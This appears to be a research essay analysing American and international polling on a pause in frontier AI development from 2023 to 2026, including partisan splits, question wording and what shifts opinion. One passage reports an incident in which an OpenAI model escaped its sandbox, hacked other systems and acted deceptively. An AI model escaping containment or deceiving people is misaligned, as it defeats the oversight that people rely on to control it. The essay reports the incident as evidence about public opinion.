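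Waiting also makes a pause harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. AI chips could spread too widely to track. Better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a limit on computing power keeps getting weaker. Once a dangerous model exists, no country can prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. Barnett also lists political risks, and considers society's dependence on AI harder to reverse than the influence of AI companies.

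Barnett advises taking relatively easy steps now that would let governments restrain development later. These preparations would shorten the delay between a swing in opinion and a restriction that works, and they wouldn't use up a country's attempt at a pause if it gets only one.

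## The view that support is shallow and each country's politics decides

Sceptics accept the poll numbers but doubt that they are a good guide to what a government could do. They think most people have no settled opinion about pausing AI until a pollster asks for one, and that the answer depends heavily on the alternatives in the question. They also think a country's parties, AI industry and foreign rivalries can keep even firm opinion from changing policy. If the sceptics are right, a swing in one country is weak evidence about another, because the same opinion could lead to restrictions in one and not in the other.

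### Answers made up on the spot

Support for a pause is usually compared with support for banning factory farming. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, a research group, reported that 49% of American adults supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* points out that this is odd, since only around 1% of Americans appear to be vegetarian and 97% of people in the same survey agreed that eating meat is a personal choice. The headline figures also left out people with no opinion. Including them lowers support to 42% for the factory farming ban and 43% for the slaughterhouse ban.

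Rethink Priorities then asked a fuller question, which told respondents that some members of Congress wanted to make slaughterhouses illegal, explained what slaughterhouses are for, and gave an argument on each side. Support was 8% among the half of the 700 respondents who also had to explain their answer, and 20% among the other half. In a second survey, of 2,698 people who all had to explain their answer, 16% supported the ban and 68% opposed it. The estimates from the first survey are rough, so it is unclear how much difference explaining made. The 20% could be anything from 11% to 35%, but even 35% is well below 43%.

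Some of the original supporters had probably misunderstood the question. When other researchers repeated it, 27% of those who backed a slaughterhouse ban then said they hadn't realized it would leave them without meat. Others may have disapproved of how farms treat animals without wanting a ban. The issue is also a very low priority for the public. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* found that 45% of American respondents backed a ban on factory farming, but only 1% of respondents put the subject among their country's top three issues. People could likewise readily endorse a pause on AI in a survey but give it little weight when they vote.

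People who defend the AI polls reply that respondents would give up much less under a pause. A slaughterhouse ban would take away something most of them buy every week, while a halt to training new models would leave them with every AI product they already use. They may also feel less pressure to give a respectable answer about AI than about cruelty to animals. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities looked for such pressure by asking people whether AI was likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and how many other Americans they thought would say so. About 9% considered it at least moderately likely, and the average guess about other people was 18%. If respondents had been exaggerating their own fears, one might have expected the guess about others to be the lower figure, although they may have overestimated other people's fears.

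The same survey, of 2,444 adults, also asked about a pause in more neutral wording. The question said that "some" technology leaders had signed the open letter, where YouGov had said more than 1,000, and added that other leaders disagreed. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. YouGov's wordings that month had found about 60% support. Support for a pause was therefore roughly a sixth lower under the more balanced question, while support for banning slaughterhouses fell by more than half. The two sets of arguments may not have been equally persuasive, but the comparison suggests that support for a pause was much firmer than support for a slaughterhouse ban.

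People who supported a pause did not necessarily care much about it. In the same survey, 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 4% picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war, and more people expected AI to do good than harm. Rethink Priorities warned that answers to its own questions might be "pseudo-opinions". The survey took place in the first weeks of public debate about a pause.

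### What else is on offer

In a more recent survey, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. When the choice was between a ban on systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban. The institute called the policy a "ban", but it was really a pause, because it would last only until research proved such systems safe.

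The 63% figure is close to what pollsters get when they describe a pause and offer no alternative. Respondents in those polls may be comparing the pause with doing nothing. People can consistently prefer standards to a pause and a pause to no rules (standards beat no rules by 78% to 8%). But that would make a pause many people's second choice, and legislators can nearly always offer them something milder. The institute found the same pattern with local data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. With identical wording, 57% chose to ban them when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

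However, the description of the standards was generous. Companies would have to build in guardrails that stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. Anyone who believed these guardrails would work had little reason to want a pause. Many advocates of a pause want one because they think nobody yet knows how to make such guardrails reliable, and mentioning that doubt might have narrowed the gap.

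In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This also amounts to a conditional halt, though on a more alarming kind of system, and people tend to agree with statements that a poll puts to them. Over two days, one pollster thus measured support for stopping some AI development until it is safe at 21%, 63% and 82%.

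Rivalry with China changes the answers too. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 preferred the careful approach and 2 in 10 the rapid one. That margin is large for a question that appealed directly to national rivalry, but "careful" is a mild word, and a voter could choose it without accepting that China would get ahead.

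Other pollsters have included the risk of falling behind in their questions. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 voters, in which a majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) covers a Politico poll from that September that asked about slowing down. In that poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Support looks weakest where the question came closest to what a pause might involve, but the polls differ in date and method, so wording may not explain all of the difference.

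China may also affect who supports caution. In the 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41% of those under 35. But in the Fox News poll, where the alternative to caution was staying ahead of China, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to choose speed. A likely reason is that older Americans care more about their country leading in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 56% of people aged 65 and over thought this extremely or very important, against 26% of those under 30. The age group most worried about AI is therefore also the one that most wants the United States to lead, and a campaign against a pause could appeal to that wish.

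### The same opinion under different governments

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give reasons to doubt that countries whose people want similar things regulate AI in similar ways, as they would if opinion decided policy. In December 2025 they surveyed more than 14,000 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people pairs of invented policies with varying features and work out from their choices how much each feature matters. The policies put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

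Across the seven countries, people chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India and too small to distinguish from chance in China.

American respondents were therefore among the keenest on safety, yet Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American approach, which emphasises innovation and the market, to be the least consistent with what citizens want. Sceptics would expect this mismatch if something other than public opinion were deciding policy. In the same experiment, respondents in five countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. A pause would most need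 the agreement of these two rivals.

These results are only indirect evidence about a pause, because the policies concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. People's preferences did not depend on whether they placed themselves on the left or the right, but those who saw AI as risky or unpredictable cared more about safety, which counts against the sceptics. Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion to change as people experience what AI does. If perceived danger matters more than ideology in all these countries, a frightening event could move opinion in several of them, whatever their governments then did.

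A country's willingness to back a pause also depends on the AI industry's weight in its economy. Most of the companies that would have to stop training frontier models are American or Chinese, so a German government could endorse a pause at little cost to its own firms, while an American government would be interrupting an investment boom at home. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht expects even a ban on building data centres to crash the AI market. People with a bigger stake in the economy may also be less cautious. In the seven-country experiment, respondents with high incomes, degrees and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than others.

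### Whether the parties will divide

Sceptics share Elmore's worry in 2023 that people might turn against a pause because the wrong politician had adopted it. Voters often take their view from an elite cue, a public stand by a politician or another prominent figure. If the two American parties took opposite sides, a majority drawn from both could shrink to roughly one party's supporters.

At first there was little sign of a partisan divide. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that support for a pause did not differ by political identity, although Democrats were keener on a federal regulator. Local officials were more divided. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republicans were consistently less favourable to regulation, but the gap seemed to be closing and a majority of Republican officials had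 come to support regulation.

By June 2026 the AI Policy Institute was calling partisan differences "negligible". The institute campaigns on AI policy, wrote its own questions and benefits if legislators think its cause is nonpartisan, so the finding needs checking against other polls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults conducted in September, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers 1,330 citizens surveyed in February and March. Fox News polled voters again in May.

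| Source | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it | 84% | 83% |
| AI Policy Institute | The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
| Fox News | Protecting the public interest should be the priority | 83% | 77% |
| Pew Research Center | US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 34% | 54% |
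| Fox News | The US should coordinate regulation with other countries | about 60% | about 40% |
| Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |

The small gaps between the parties in the institute's survey look real for the questions it asked, though the survey is too small to measure them precisely. It included about 339 Republicans, and if it included a similar number of Democrats, the margin of error on a gap is about 7 points after allowing for weighting. A measured gap of 5 points could therefore be anything from none to 12. Labow also reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to prioritise human control of AI.

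But the gaps in the lower half of the table aren't "negligible". The parties agree that AI should be safe and controllable, but differ by 20 points or more on its speed, on current regulation and on other countries. Some of this difference probably reflects who is in power, since a Democrat who thinks the government has done too little is also criticising a Republican administration. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, based on a survey from February 2026, found that Democrats had overtaken Republicans in doubting the government's ability to regulate AI. The disagreement about other countries is the most awkward for supporters of a pause. The AI Policy Institute found a gap of only 6 points on working with other countries, but it asked about coordinating standards with allies, and a pause would have to include China.

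So far the parties' supporters differ in degree. More than half of Republicans still think that AI is moving too fast and that the government has done too little. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that 54% of Trump voters who don't identify with his MAGA movement put safety first even if China develops faster, while those who do were evenly split, at 42% each. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, AI regulation produced the smallest partisan gap of the issues tested, though it was still 65 points. Many voters don't yet associate the issue with a party, but they could quickly start to if party leaders chose opposite sides.

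### A good policy that might be bad politics

Some people who would welcome a pause still think campaigning for one is a mistake. Leicht considers a pause "bad policy and worse politics", but aims the political argument at readers who care mainly about preventing a catastrophe. Leicht was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centres.

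On this view, congressional interest in a pause comes mostly from the populist left and the populist right, whose earlier joint causes, such as a cap on credit card interest, made no progress. Moderates control the votes a bill needs, and condemning a pause is an easy way for them to show that their own proposals are not hostile to technology. Leicht notes that two moderate Democrats attacked the bill within hours.

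Leicht thinks enacting a pause could be worse than failing to enact one. A coalition large enough to do it would include people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, and each of these groups is larger than the group worried about catastrophe. The larger groups would want a domestic victory before the next election. An international treaty would take much longer, so Congress would probably enact the pause without one. Computing power, money and talent would then move abroad, perhaps to countries where voters have no say.

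The evidence about moderates is thin because it comes from early reactions to one bill, sponsored by two politicians on the left of their party. Different sponsors might get a different response. The point about treaties is better supported, because most Republicans and nearly half of all voters in the Fox News poll wanted the United States to act independently.

Campaigners often answer that radical demands make moderate ones acceptable. Climate activists in Britain demanded net-zero emissions by 2025, and some observers credit them with bringing the 2050 target into the mainstream. Leicht replies that this works for the climate because almost any cut in emissions helps, whereas an incomplete pause could leave the world less safe. Moderates may also take up the popular worry about jobs and ignore the worry about catastrophe.

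Another suggestion is that campaigners could seek much the same result under a different name, by asking that companies prove their systems safe before training or releasing them. Groups that oppose new housing rarely say they want to stop it. They ask for homes that are affordable and spare the countryside, and if no builder can meet those conditions, nobody builds. Polls give the suggestion some support. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour of a federal regulator for AI and 51% in favour of a pause. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% supported requiring companies to demonstrate control first, and standards had far more support than a "ban".

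Opponents would soon attack the test as a pause if no company could pass it. If companies could pass it only on paper, development would continue and the public might conclude that the government had dealt with the danger.

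## How American opinion moved between 2023 and 2026

Nobody appears to have asked Americans about a pause in the same words in 2023 and again by 2026. The most repeated question, about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, drew 69% support in a YouGov poll on 3 April 2023 and 61% about a week later. The Sentience Institute put the same question to 1,099 adults between May and July, in a one-time supplement to its regular survey. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reported slightly more support than in YouGov's first poll. All three polls took place in the first few months after the open letter.

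In 2025 Verasight and the Future of Life Institute each described a different pause, so their results can't extend the series. The Sentience Institute ran another survey and another supplement that year, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) contains no results on a pause. To follow opinion up to 2026, we have to rely on questions about worry and a few about regulation, bans and data centres.

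### Where opinion stood in 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compares five surveys. Three come from series that began in 2025 or earlier: Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Gallup and Bentley University's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys taken a few months apart. Ipsos carried out the fifth for ABC News and the Washington Post.

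| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Harm or good in one's own daily life | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Impact on the United States over ten years | 39% | 18% |
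| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

All five pollsters found more negative views than positive ones. Excluding Ipsos, for which the table gives only the strongest answers, the negative share ranges from 39% to 55%. That 16-point range is wider than any national change in opinion these pollsters recorded between one round and the next. Much of it probably comes from the answers people could choose. Pew offered a middle option, which 37% took, while Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more good and more harm. Comparing Gallup's latest figure with Quinnipiac's could therefore suggest a large shift in opinion when there was none.

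Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random. To warn about opt-in polls, he cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked a random sample the same question and found 3%. YouGov's panel is open to volunteers, so its pause polls would not have qualified for Roser's comparison.

### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

Pew has the longest of these series. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who were more concerned than excited, in percent:

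| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all the national rise in concern came in less than eight months, between mid-December 2022 and the start of August 2023. ChatGPT was a few weeks old at the start of that period, and the open letter came out in the middle of it. Concern has barely changed since. The latest rise, from 50% to 52%, is within the margin of error. That margin was 1.8 points for the 2026 survey, and if it was the same for the 2025 survey, the margin on the change is about 2.5 points (1.8 × 1.41).

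Pew's two changes in method could not explain the jump, because neither happened between December 2022 and August 2023. The 2021 question, unlike later versions, defined AI first and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew also surveyed its panel entirely online until June 2024, after which it interviewed some members by telephone.

YouGov first asked Americans about a pause in April 2023, while concern about AI was rising sharply. That timing weakens one argument for a long-standing majority in favour of a pause. Two-thirds of Americans may have favoured one all along, or many of them may have begun to that spring, and no earlier poll shows which.

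Rethink Priorities found a longer rise in worry about AI. Its Pulse surveys ask how much people worry in their daily lives about AI's impact on them and on society. In April 2023, about 28% said at least a fair amount. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024) put the figure at 41% among 4,890 adults surveyed between July and September 2024. In the second wave, from February to April 2025, it was 44% among about 5,600 adults.

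Rethink Priorities also compared the whole range of answers, using the probability that a randomly chosen person in the later survey worries more than one in the earlier survey, where 50% means no difference. The probability was 59% from April 2023 to early 2025, a modest increase in worry, and 51% between the two Pulse waves, so worry had almost stopped rising by early 2025 on this measure too. Pew's question might have missed some of the increase before then, because a person who is already more concerned than excited can become far more worried without changing their answer.

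### The turn in 2026

Quinnipiac's telephone polls recorded a sharper change. Between the polls it published in April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share who thought it would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who thought it would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

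The 11-point rise is too large to be chance. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, including the design effect. If the 2025 poll had a similar margin, the margin on the change is about 4.7 points, so the true rise was probably between 6 and 16 points. The share with no answer fell by 7 points, from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell by only 4, from 38% to 34%. On balance, the rise came more from people forming a negative view than from people giving up a positive one.

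In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup also found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years fell from 75% to 73%, then rose to 79%. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had been improving for two years, but then slipped from 31% to 27%.

Concern about AI fell before 2025, so part of the later rise may be a return to earlier levels. On Gallup's main question, the worsening after 2025 only returned opinion of AI to its 2023 level, and trust in businesses was still slightly higher than in 2023. One of Quinnipiac's questions has a similar dip. Among employed people, 24% were at least somewhat concerned in May 2023 that AI would make their job obsolete, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. Quinnipiac has no 2023 figure for its question about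 daily life, so part of the 11-point rise on that question may also be a recovery from an unusually low point. Expectations of job losses, however, were higher in Gallup's 2026 poll than in any earlier year. Pew also found them rising, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, on a question about the next 20 years.

It is less clear why answers to Pew's main question stayed flat while answers to the other two moved. The reason may be that Pew asks how AI makes people feel, while Gallup and Quinnipiac ask them to judge its effects. Pew's middle option isn't enough to explain the difference, because Gallup offers one too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asks about AI's impact on the country over ten years, found no significant change within 2026, with 42% expecting a negative impact in February and March and 39% in June and July. So not every kind of worry rose, though YouGov's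 *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a further increase that September.

### Repeated questions about restrictions

The Sentience Institute has the longest series of surveys about a prohibition. Its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asks about banning the development of sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as suffering. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. The 2024 survey had 1,099 respondents, equivalent to a simple random sample of 1,023. If the earlier surveys were about as large, the margin of error on a change between two surveys is a little over 4 points, so the 8-point rise since 2021 is too large to be chance, but the 4-point rise since 2023 might not be.

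These figures leave out people who gave no opinion, so they overstate support among the whole public. In late 2024 the institute asked the same questions of 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, an online service, using its "representative sample" option. Support for the ban was 57%, 9 points lower than in the main survey. The surrounding questions may also matter. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports 69% support for a ban on sentient AI in 2023, 7 points above that year's main survey. The higher figure apparently comes from the supplement, which focused on safety. A change in questionnaire or recruitment could therefore have produced a difference as large as the whole three-year trend.

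A ban on sentient AI is also a different proposal from a pause on frontier AI, since someone could support the ban out of concern for the machines. In 2023 the institute asked a closer question, and 63% supported banning general AI smarter than humans, but that question has no published trend up to 2026.

Rethink Priorities' Pulse surveys repeatedly asked whether people agreed that developers should accelerate AI to gain its benefits instead of focusing on risks. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average answer in 2025 was −0.3, compared with +1.2 for a statement that AI poses significant danger. Agreement with acceleration and worry about AI had both risen since 2024, which one would not expect if worry directly drove opposition to faster development. But both increases were tiny, and the 2025 survey came before the turn in 2026.

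The polling series that reach 2026 concern regulation and data centres. Quinnipiac University found that the share of people who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% between April 2025 and March 2026. The margin of error on that change is about 4 points if the two polls were equally precise, so the increase was probably real but may have been very small. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68% during 2026. The 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7.

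Opposition to data centres moved much further. The share of adults who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, a gain of 11.8 points (interval 6.9 to 16.6). Among the 1,241 respondents who took part in both surveys, opposition rose by 12.5 points (interval 9.0 to 16.1), so a change in who answered cannot account for the rise. Support fell from 21% to 14%.

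This is the clearest recent evidence that Americans' willingness to stop something connected with AI can grow within months. It is weaker evidence about a pause on AI itself, because people can object to a data centre for reasons unrelated to frontier models. In March, Quinnipiac asked people who opposed a local data centre about three possible reasons. Electricity costs were part of the reason for 72%, water use for 64% and noise for 41%.

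YouGov has come closest to asking about a slowdown. In its poll with the Economist on 9–11 May 2026, 71% said AI was advancing too fast and 2% said too slowly. In a later YouGov poll, from 29 May to 1 June, 65% said too quickly, 22% about right and 1% too slowly. YouGov describes the two questions as similar but not identical, so the 6-point difference is not evidence that concern fell. Saying that AI is advancing too fast is also a weaker position than asking a government to slow it.

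### The speed of the changes

The changes are easier to compare as points per month. This section treats Gallup's yearly surveys as 12 months apart and measures the other intervals between the surveys' midpoints or publication dates.

| Series | Answer | Period | Change | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | Dec 2022–Aug 2023 | 38% to 52% | 1.8 |
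| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | Aug 2023–June 2026 | 52% to 52% | 0 |
| Rethink Priorities | Worry at least a fair amount | Apr 2023–summer 2024 | 28% to 41% | 0.8 |
| Rethink Priorities | Worry at least a fair amount | Summer 2024–spring 2025 | 41% to 44% | 0.4 |
| Gallup | More harm than good | 2023–2025 | 40% to 31% | −0.4 |
| Gallup | More harm than good | 2025–2026 | 31% to 39% | 0.7 |
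| Quinnipiac University | More harm in daily life | Apr 2025–Mar 2026 | 44% to 55% | 1.0 |
| Quinnipiac University | Fewer jobs | Apr 2025–Mar 2026 | 56% to 70% | 1.2 |
| Quinnipiac University | Too little regulation | Apr 2025–Mar 2026 | 69% to 74% | 0.4 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose local data centres | Early to mid-2026 | 49% to 61% | 3.0 |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Ban sentient AI | 2021–late 2024 | 58% to 66% | 0.2 |

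A monthly rate is an average, so Pew's 14-point rise could have been spread evenly over the spring of 2023 or happened mostly in one fortnight. We can't tell which from one survey at each end. The fast rates also don't last. At 1.8 points a month, every American would have been more concerned than excited by the end of 2025, but the rise had stopped by Pew's next survey. People who expect opinion to jump can cite early 2023 and the data centres, but Pew's plateau suggests that a jump need not lead to a longer rise.

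### Young adults and Democrats moved most

Concern about AI changed substantially within some age groups even though the national figures stayed flat. In Pew's surveys, concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in August 2024 to 55% in June 2026, or about 0.7 points a month. Between 2023 and 2026, concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. The two changes nearly cancelled out. The older group went from being 17 points more concerned than the youngest in 2023 to 8 points less concerned in 2026.

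If each of Pew's surveys reached about 400 adults under 30, the margin of error on a change between two surveys would be about 7 points, before accounting for weighting. The 8-point rise in the last year barely exceeds that margin, but the 16-point rise over two years is more than twice as large.

Gallup found the same pattern. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share seeing more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Young people had begun to turn against AI by 2025, while the country as a whole was still softening towards it. The national figure was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, so older people must have become less negative. If under-30s are about a fifth of adults, the share among everyone else fell from roughly 43% to 37%. Concern about jobs may partly explain the change among young people. In one year, the share who expected AI to reduce the number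 of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41%.

Opt-in polls can give a very different picture of young people from random samples. In YouGov's opt-in poll at the end of May, adults under 30 were the age group most favourable to a data centre in their community, with 32% in support and 50% opposed. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's random sample a few weeks later, they were the least favourable, with 8% in support and 70% opposed. The Annenberg survey also let people answer "neither", but that doesn't explain why the order of the age groups reversed. Pew and Gallup both recruit at random, so their agreement is better evidence that young Americans have become more worried.

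Democrats have begun to worry about AI more than Republicans, who used to be the more concerned party. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports Pew's finding that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. A year later, the figures were 49% and 56%. Opposition to data centres rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, but the sample is too small to say which party's opposition rose more.

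### How far worry can stand in for support

In the 2025 Pulse survey, people who worried more about AI tended to be less supportive of accelerating it. The turn against AI in 2026 would have raised support for a pause if that link held over time, but a single survey can't show whether it did.

Quinnipiac's figures fit the idea better than they first appear to. Worry about harm rose by 11 points and demand for regulation by only 5, but 69% already wanted more regulation in 2025, which left fewer people to persuade. The rise in worry equals about a fifth of the 56% who did not yet expect more harm than good, and the rise in demand for regulation equals about a sixth of the 31% who did not yet think regulation was too weak. If support for a pause had started at 67% and grown in the same proportion as demand for regulation, it would have gained about 5 points in the year. The margin of error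 on a change between two polls of 1,000 people is about 4 points, so even a well-designed repeat of a pause question might only just detect that gain.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys are evidence against using general worry about AI to gauge support for restrictions. Opposition to data centres rose by almost 12 points in four months, while expectations about AI's effect on the country did not become more negative. Demand for a restriction can change without a change in general worry, and worry could also change without a change in demand.

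Much of the increase in worry since 2025 concerns jobs, and someone who fears unemployment might want retraining, taxes on AI companies or limits on how employers use AI rather than a pause. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, but only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anyone built superintelligence, and 50% disagreed. Most people who are uneasy about the pace evidently don't share the fear that leads many campaigners to demand a pause. They might still support one, but we can't infer how many would from their worry about jobs or electricity bills.

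## What moves opinion within weeks

Polls taken months apart can show a jump in concern about AI without showing what caused it. Political scientists commonly explain quick shifts in opinion in four ways: a sudden event, a cue from leaders, a surge of attention that later fades, and a reaction to something the government has just done. They developed these explanations by studying subjects such as war, inflation, pollution and public spending. Small tests of messages give some direct evidence that events and leaders affect opinion on AI. The evidence for the other two explanations still comes mostly from other subjects.

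### Sudden events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied trigger events, which he called "focusing events". He defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, with the harm falling on an identifiable place or group. The public learns of such an event at almost the same time as policymakers, so officials and companies can't settle on a response before the public knows about it. If Birkland is right, attention should rise sharply within days. Whether policy then changes depends partly on people who already wanted a change. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, an article on Birkland's and related theories, describes how they use stories to give the event a meaning and to argue for policies that would prevent another.

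The most direct evidence on AI came partly by luck, from two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they react to each part. The July script told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

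Between the rounds, details came out about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the sealed environment meant to contain it, then hacked other systems and acted deceptively. The August script replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident, and Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Participants who might have dismissed the danger as speculation now had a real example, and many were horrified.

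The comparison is weak evidence at best, because Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random and reports neither group sizes nor scores. It also made other changes between the rounds that could have helped, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, and admitting that the risks sound like science fiction.

Most participants had not heard of the incident before they arrived, so it had not worked as a focusing event for them. It became persuasive only when somebody told them about it. A serious incident may therefore change few people's minds unless campaigners or the press publicize it. The groups also provide little evidence about support for a pause, which was not among the six policies in the script. In July, participants had supported those policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so hearing about the incident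 seems to have changed their view of the danger more than their view of what to do.

### Leaders who agree and leaders who split

John Zaller's account of elite cues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) starts from the fact that people pay very different amounts of attention to politics. In his model, people receive messages from leaders and the media, accept those that fit their party and values, and answer pollsters with whatever ideas come to mind. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes describe two patterns that follow from this. When leaders agree, support for their position rises with political knowledge, because attentive people hear the message most. When leaders disagree, the best-informed people on each side move furthest apart. American opinion on the Vietnam War shifted from the first pattern to the second between 1964 and 1970.

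President Nixon's unexpected imposition of wage and price controls in the summer of 1971 is an unusually clear example of a rapid shift in opinion, because researchers were already surveying political activists at the time. *The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) reports that support among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% virtually overnight, while Democratic activists had mostly favoured controls already. The general public became about 10 points more favourable within weeks. That is faster than any change in the American survey series on AI, but Nixon was popular and commentators across the political spectrum backed him. A president who endorsed a pause over his own party's opposition might split the public instead.

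Nobody has yet identified a comparable test on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* finds early bipartisan support for AI policy among legislators, even for more controversial kinds of regulation, partly because partisan cues were not yet established. In March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) still described AI as an issue that had not strongly polarised advanced democracies.

Republicans and Democrats have begun to differ in their views of particular AI companies. In a Harris poll covered by Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because Republicans may have warmed to OpenAI for other reasons. Anthropic fits the theory less well. It angered the Trump administration by refusing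 to lift safeguards on its technology, yet the partisan gap in its score was 1 point, perhaps because few respondents had heard of the dispute.

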